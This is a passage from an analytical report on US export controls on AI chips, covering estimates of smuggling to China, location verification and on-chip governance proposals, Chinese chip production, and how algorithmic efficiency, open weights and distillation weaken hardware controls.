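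The estimate also depends heavily on two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, but if Nvidia has found nearly all of them, the estimate should be lower. Later allegations could raise it. Grunewald cites a report, based on two unnamed people, that Chinese companies working with the former Megaspeed executive moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much of that total overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

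*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a supply-chain study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that factories consistently ship more AI chips than the data centers outside China appear to contain. It cites customs data as support. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. The figures differ because Taiwan lists a server's first destination and China lists where it was made, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers arriving in China from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary business servers.

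Comparing the 1.5 gigawatts with the other estimates requires an assumption about which chips use the power. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. A B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, which gives about 840,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Both figures would be lower if some of the power went to cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a total of up to 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt each. The SemiAnalysis figure is thus about two to three times Epoch AI's median, though it covers almost a year more.

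Public customs data support only part of this estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is about 27,500 servers, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that outsiders cannot check. The customs category also includes ordinary servers and AI hardware that China may lawfully import. Comparing shipments with installed chips would wrongly count chips that are in storage or in unreported data centers. But Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow is chips reexported from the United States, which would not appear in the Southeast Asian figures.

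These estimates are less independent than they look, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS and both rely on many of the same news reports. SemiAnalysis's evidence is more independent but the least transparent. Together, the estimates make it likely that smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of chips by the end of 2025, but they do not show whether the total was closer to 300,000 or to well over a million.

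### How a chip can prove where it is not

Location verification would give officials something they now lack: a way to check a chip without visiting it. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time, t. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so

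maximum distance = 300,000 kilometers a second × t ÷ 2,

or 150 kilometers for every millisecond.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Chip is at most this far from Singapore | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | The chip is not on Hainan or in mainland China |
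| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | The same |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | The chip could be in Malaysia on a slow connection, or in China |

The calculation is deliberately cautious because signals in ordinary fiber-optic cable travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light. A real answer from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds. Congestion and slow equipment can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast answer rules out China. If the answer is slow, the chip could still be outside China and needs another test. The method needs trusted servers close to the chips, especially near China's borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to answer within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

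The method would not recover a smuggled chip. A chip in Shenzhen could stay offline, but BIS would then know which chip was missing and who had last reported owning it. Some honest owners keep their data centers off the internet, so officials would need another way to check those centers. A skilled attacker who extracted a chip's key could use a second device in Malaysia to answer in its place.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A check on a chip in Johor has the same result whether the customer is a Malaysian hospital or Alibaba. The checks would help enforce limits on where chips go, but not the November 2026 limit on renting them to Chinese companies.

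### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require verification of where advanced chips are. It is not yet law, but in mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense authorization act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As drafted, the bill allows verification by facility inspections, company attestations or signal-based checks. The choice of method matters because an attestation is another written promise, and a smuggler willing to sign a false export certificate would sign a false attestation too.

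The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsored the bill, so his account is not neutral, but the technique requires little more than a clock and a digital signature.

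Nvidia's main public objection is about security. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* quotes its warning that kill switches or backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that endorses the bill, replies that location verification needs no kill switch, backdoor or hardware change. That is right about the basic method, since signing a number doesn't let anyone read a chip's data or turn it off. The objection is stronger against mechanisms that can disable a chip. Even location checks require someone to protect the keys and servers, and foreign customers may not trust an American assurance that a chip reports only its distance.

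BIS may not need the bill, because it could make periodic location checks a condition of export licenses, as CNAS points out. When CNAS wrote this, sales to most of Southeast Asia needed no license, so BIS could not have imposed the condition on them. Since the November 2026 rule, those sales often need a license.

### Which limits could be built into chips

CNAS describes two proposals that would go further and restrict what a chip can do. Bandwidth limits like those BIS suggested in 2023 would make smuggled chips of little use for the largest training runs. Offline licensing would let a chip perform a certain number of operations per license, then slow it down or stop it until its owner obtained another. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working properly, even if it never connected to the internet.

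*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The table gives these ratings where they exist. The rating for location checks comes from CNAS, and the rating for offline licensing follows from offline licensing's dependence on a secure meter.

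| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country-level location checks | Ready to implement | Cannot identify users; an attacker might extract the key |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Miss privately owned hardware and customers who use several providers |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power and network use | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
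| Metering of a data center's electricity | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from other supercomputing |
| A secure meter of operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Offline licensing | No readier than the meter it needs | Physical tampering; a design flaw could disable lawful users' chips |

The methods that are ready mostly depend on a cooperative data center. Software that recognizes AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but a tenant could alter its workload to avoid detection. Usage records could still help enforce the remote-access limit, because an honest cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents.

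A secure meter would take little space. One design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's basic software can access them. The difficulty is building a meter that still works when a government laboratory can physically attack the chip. Ansari argues that a meter need not withstand every attack if it reliably shows inspectors that someone has tampered with it. This standard is reasonable for a treaty that lets inspectors in, but it helps much less with a smuggled chip in a building that no American official can enter.

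Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that another four years would pass before enough of the world's chips had it. If the companies began now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in China would not have the meter, and their owners would have no reason to add one.

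## Measuring how much computing power the controls deny

Chinese companies get AI computing power by buying foreign chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad, or buying chips made in China. In early 2026 they had roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents from these four sources combined, about a seventh of what the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. It is harder to say how much more they would have had without export controls.

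### Four sources of supply

The totals in the last column come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counted chips using company accounts, press reports and simulations. The yearly figures combine several sources and are rougher.

| Source | Added in 2025 | Added in 2026 | Total in early 2026 (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | about 50,000 | about 40,000 | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) |
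| Smuggled | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | roughly 0.5–1.2 million | 452,000 (193,500–1.3 million) |
| Made in China | about 630,000 | about 1.1 million | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) |
| Rented abroad | no estimate | about 1 million in use | 1.0 million (0.6–1.8 million) |
| All four | | | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) |

Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a license only until April 2025. If its 1.5 million H20 sales were spread evenly from early 2024, about 330,000 fell in 2025, with the computing power of 50,000 H100s. For 2026, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. That estimate excludes about 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong and the 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered. Those cards need no license, so each has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, and together they would add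 at most 900,000 H100-equivalents.

The 2026 smuggling figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, or 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, minus the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates arrived through 2025. It mixes two methods and could easily be wrong by half. Excluding rented computing power, China thus added about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 1.6 to 2.3 million in 2026.

Rentals are the least certain part of the calculation. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts them anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. A forecast from before the November 2026 rule, summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), had them growing from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models mainly on rented chips, which is evidence against ChinaTalk's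 doubt that Chinese companies can use such chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk cites the delay in sending data overseas, but the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, so the distance to the customer hardly matters.

Other figures allow a rough check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated how much computing China's AI workloads require and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though it describes this method as less precise than counting chips. Chinese officials reported 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the figure at 1,590 exaflops by the end of the year, or 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the research firm IDC had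 projected only 1,037 exaflops for that date.

The estimate also depends on the unit. China's 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. Measured by bandwidth, the April 2025 restriction on the H20 denied China eight times as much as the table implies.

### What Chinese factories produce

Huawei makes most of China's AI computing power. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites estimates of 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 805,000 expected for 2025. Epoch AI puts 2025 production at 800,000 and expects 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table breaks down the 2026 estimate by type of memory, which determines how many of each chip Huawei can make.

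| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

On these figures, 43 percent of Huawei's 2026 computing power depends on foreign HBM. The estimate for smuggled HBM is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

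The newer 950 counts for less than the 910C when both are measured against an H100. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, while the 910C counts as nearly four-fifths of an H100 because of its 16-bit speed. The 950's advantage is that it can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

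Other Chinese companies sell nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. ChinaTalk counted about 1.2 million from nine firms, led by Alibaba's chip unit with 470,000, Baidu's with 200,000 and Cambricon with 170,000. Together these chips have the computing power of about 204,000 H100s, or 23 percent of the domestic total. The yearly figures for Chinese production in the first table assume a similar share for these companies. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, it has to compete with Huawei for factory capacity at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

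### Yield, factories and memory

Huawei probably weakened the 950 to get more working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints them. Defects fall at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters to illustrate how defects affect larger dies. If 70 percent of those chips work, there are about 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. At that rate, only 18 percent of the 910C's dies, at 665 square millimeters each, would have no defects, compared with 35 percent of the 950's dies, at about 400. Manufacturers can still use some of the defective dies by switching off the damaged parts.

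Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei's 950s. A wafer holds roughly 150 dies of the 950's size, and each chip uses two. If 53 dies work, a wafer supplies 26 chips, and Huawei would need about 3,400 wafers a month for all its 950s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, though phone chips and other customers take much of it. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

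Controls on chipmaking equipment have limited the quality of Chinese chips more than the number of dies produced. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. But Chinese companies could still buy plenty of other equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024, more than half of it with American companies.

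Contract manufacturing was an even larger gap in the controls. Huawei used an intermediary to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so the 1.25 million chips of these types in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC. The January 2025 rule that makes factories presume an advanced chip is controlled, which BIS tightened in November 2026, should make this much harder to repeat, but it could not recover the dies Huawei already had.

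Memory is now the main limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 control took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM. Gulf News carried a report, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that Huawei would roughly double production of the 910C in 2026, but production is falling according to Epoch AI's figures.

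Epoch AI may overestimate the supply of Chinese HBM. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei has not said who supplies the HBM it ships. Without the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 14 percent lower.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips should raise its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte to 9 times, so its output would be about 100 times as large. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times its domestic HBM supply that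 year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Making up for weaker chips with larger systems

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The CloudMatrix can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for a rack of Nvidia's GB200s.

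The drawback of linking so many chips is that it uses more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack about 145, so Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computation. China can probably afford this. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a CloudMatrix all year costs about $390,000, while 384 chips at $20,000 each cost $7.7 million. The bigger problem is supply, because linking can make the available chips more useful, but each system still uses up hundreds of scarce chips and their HBM.

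The benefits also shrink as systems grow. In a CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, equal to about 4,100 H100s. It connects them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Data traveling between distant chips must share links and may have to wait. Huawei's software therefore has to keep most of the traffic local, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

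Software is a weakness in smaller systems too. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Measuring China's chip output in H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates what its developers can do with those chips.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead range from five times to more than thirty, mainly because they count different things.

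| Source | US advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tao, citing Epoch AI | About 5 times | Shares of world AI computing: 70 percent and 15 percent |
| Tao, citing RAND | Up to 10 times | High-performance GPU clusters |
| Rhodium Group | 6 times in 2027, or 12 with strict enforcement | Computing installed in the US and all computing available to Chinese firms |
| IFP | 31 times | Computing added in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China |

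Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares total stocks, which include chips China bought years ago. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares a single year's additions. Its figure of 31 assumes a complete ban with no smuggling, which the United States has never achieved.

US-headquartered cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. That is about 9 times the 1.8 million inside China, but less than 6 times the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use, which includes rented chips. Some of those rented chips belong to the same American companies, so the second ratio counts them on both sides.

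### How much of the gap the controls explain

The United States would have a large lead in computing power even without export controls, because its companies spend more on data centers. Measuring the effect of the controls therefore requires an estimate of how much Chinese companies would have bought without them. China has 14 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million. If its share without the controls had matched its share of the world economy, about 17 percent, it would have 3.4 million, and the controls would have denied it 600,000. If its share had been 30 percent, the controls would have denied it 3.2 million, more than it has now. If its share would have been no higher than 14 percent, the controls have not reduced its total.

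These calculations also assume that, without the controls, world production would have been the same and Chinese companies would have used as many domestic chips. Neither is certain. With free access to TSMC, Huawei might have made far more chips, or it might have lost most of its customers to Nvidia. Beijing's own restrictions further complicate the estimates. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, the Chinese government is withholding computing power equal to a fifth of the country's total.

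The effect of a change in the controls is easier to estimate. In Rhodium's model, strict action against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licenses, raises American AI computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. With American computing power unchanged, that means China's falls by half. This is consistent with Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, though a fall that large implies that Chinese companies would find few substitutes. After 2027, the result depends increasingly on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand. With strict enforcement, Rhodium projects an American lead in 2030 of 17 times if they expand slowly and 5 times if they expand quickly.

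### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favors strict controls, reports similar public statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. The latest examples are the warnings of delayed models that followed the November 2026 rule.

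A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a late product or win support from Beijing, but buyers' behavior also suggests that chips are scarce. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that show Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Prices are better evidence of a shortage. An eight-chip H200 server on the mainland costs more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000), or over $110,000 per chip, several times the normal price. Beijing's import restrictions and the worldwide memory shortage probably account for part of the difference.

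The shortage affects some developers more than others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that many companies share the domestic supply, so a national total of 2.8 million does not mean any one company can assemble a very large cluster.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports denying AI technology to China's military but opposes cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market. ITIF argues that a full cutoff gives Chinese firms more reason to replace American suppliers and more customers to sell to. Its main example is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC, moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China, and released the 910B and then the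 910C. ITIF cites analysts who expected the new chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

The example is weaker than it looks. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, so the chip depended a good deal on gaps in the controls. The price advantage has also shrunk. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, but Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 in September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The chip offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $20,000, but only about half as much at $37,000.

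ITIF's own figures also show that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022. It set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The controls may have helped make the third fund larger, but they cannot explain the first, and American pressure on Huawei was only beginning when the second was set up. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, but a government already committed to the industry might have produced much the same increase without them.

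The controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But market share is a poor measure of quantity, since a company can dominate a market that is short of chips.

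Chinese chipmakers have enough buyers, but a memory shortage currently limits their production. Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 percent in two months, and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. During the shortage, extra orders mostly push up prices. Over several years, the revenue from these orders matters more, because a guaranteed market makes new factories less risky to build. CXMT could increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if China expanded much faster than analysts expect, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

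The critics have a better argument about software and design. Ascend's software improves as more developers have to use it, and Huawei plans to get around the lithography controls by stacking layers of circuits. Most of the bonding machines this requires are not under export control, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading manufacturer of them, rose from about 27 percent in early 2025 to 45 percent by the end of the year. Huawei does not expect to use stacking in an AI chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia, but it might have put less effort into the technique if it could have bought better chips from TSMC.

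### What the controls cost American companies

ITIF argues that American chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for research, and cites the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia expected after the H20 restriction. That was a real loss, but it was about 4 percent of Nvidia's estimated AI chip sales in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips that year, which would have brought in $135 billion at an assumed $30,000 each.

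The charge covered inventory and purchase commitments, not all the sales that Nvidia might have made in China later. The controls cost Nvidia those later sales only if it could have made extra chips to fill them, and in 2026 it probably could not have made many. Nvidia uses about half the world's HBM and is still reducing the memory in a future flagship chip because supplies are short, so it can usually sell elsewhere the chips that it cannot sell in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's sales to rise to 5.9 million chips in 2026, even with little legal trade with China. The controls would cost Nvidia more if the worldwide shortage ended and it had capacity to spare.

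Equipment makers may have more to lose, because China has been one of their largest markets and they cannot count on AI developers to make up for lost sales there. ITIF still supports the controls on advanced chipmaking machines, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", though it acknowledges that they impose real costs on American and allied equipment makers.

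## What hardware controls leave untouched

The United States controls chips, but its real concern is what models can do. A developer with few chips can use better algorithms to train a stronger model than those chips would otherwise allow. A buyer can also skip most of the training by downloading, imitating or stealing a model. Some military systems don't need a large model.

### Better algorithms

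Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how many operations it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to image recognition. By 2019, developers could train a model to match AlexNet, the record-setting network of 2012, with one forty-fourth of the operations. The number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months.

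Language models have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in each generation differ in size but share a training method, so they show how much capability extra computing buys when the algorithms stay the same. Multiplying the operations by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Leading models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computing explained, so the annual efficiency gain is

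e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is large. Two of the Llama generations imply a fourfold or fivefold gain per year and the third implies a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an older estimate of a threefold gain per year.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 4.6 months a developer at a fixed computing limit can train a model that used to take twice as many operations. The last column of the table applies this to the November 2026 remote-access limit, under which a Chinese company can rent, without a license, enough H100s to perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

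| Annual efficiency gain | Time to lose half its force | Time to lose nine-tenths | Time until a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today fits the remote-access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.0 years |
| 9 times | 3.8 months | 13 months | 1.7 years |

Ho and colleagues get the 9 in the bottom row by tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

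Developers usually keep secret how much computing they use for training, but Anthropic disclosed some of its figures on December 4, 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the size of the company's training runs and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

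A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, or roughly 1 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so they can still do a run of that size despite the controls. But a Chinese company might need more operations to get the same result, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Some runs may also be larger. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

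### What DeepSeek did with limited hardware

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a Chinese company making up for limited hardware with better methods. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a cluster of 32 million TPP. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It later reported that turning V3 into R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, cost another $294,000.

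These figures cover the training runs but not the research and failed experiments that came before them, or the staff. At an assumed $30,000 each, buying the H800s would have cost about $61 million. Even so, V3 was remarkably efficient. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

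Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, more than 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Meta needed more operations partly because it chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China only because of a gap in the 2022 rule. V3 shows that a skilled team could train a leading model with far fewer chips than Meta used, and it is sometimes cited as proof that chip controls do not work. But it is little evidence of what the same team could have done with the much weaker H20.

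### Why efficiency also helps the side with more chips

backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters. The usual reply is that better algorithms help everyone. If one developer has ten times as many chips as another and both adopt a method that is six times as efficient, the first still has ten times as much effective computing. It reaches each new capability first.

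How much sooner it gets there depends on the pace of progress. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. With a sixfold efficiency gain on top, effective computing grows about 26-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly 7. The lead in time is then

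ln 7.2 ÷ ln 26 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months.

Doubling the American advantage in chips would add only two and a half months to the American lead in AI. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both countries use the same algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their largest runs, but it explains why a large lead in hardware can produce a small lead in time. If AI progress speeds up, the lead in months will shrink, although each month will matter more.

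Some improvements favor large developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design like V3's, which uses only some parameters at a time, improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A company limited to small clusters would gain less from such a method even if a published paper described it in full.

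Developers also need chips to find better algorithms in the first place, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With equal labor, a company with a tenth of the research computing would make progress about 35 percent as fast. Tadepalli argues that this favors regulations that restrict computing for research. But the 35 percent estimate depends on assumed exponents, and a company that falls behind can copy published methods instead of discovering its own.

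Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so $10 billion would pay for roughly 70 of them. Most of the money must therefore go to experiments and to running models for customers rather than to the training runs themselves.

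Controls on chips can delay a Chinese company in reaching the frontier, and limit how many people it can serve or how many AI agents it can run at once. They offer little protection once a capability becomes cheap enough to use without a large data center. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version.

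### Getting a model without training it

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The most capable models of this kind are now Chinese. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of three eight-chip H100 servers. Those 24 chips have a total TPP of about 380,000, or 3 percent of the amount a data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license.

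Open models mainly help buyers who could not have trained one themselves, such as a Russian agency or a small Chinese firm. Moonshot still needed a lot of computing power to develop K3, so hardware controls can slow the release of such models. Once the weights are public, the controls limit only how many copies a buyer can run.

A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. It sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train several smaller open models. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take

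6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is less than three days' work for one H100 server. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the distilled model of that size scored 73 percent. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, a much more expensive method, and it scored only 47 percent.

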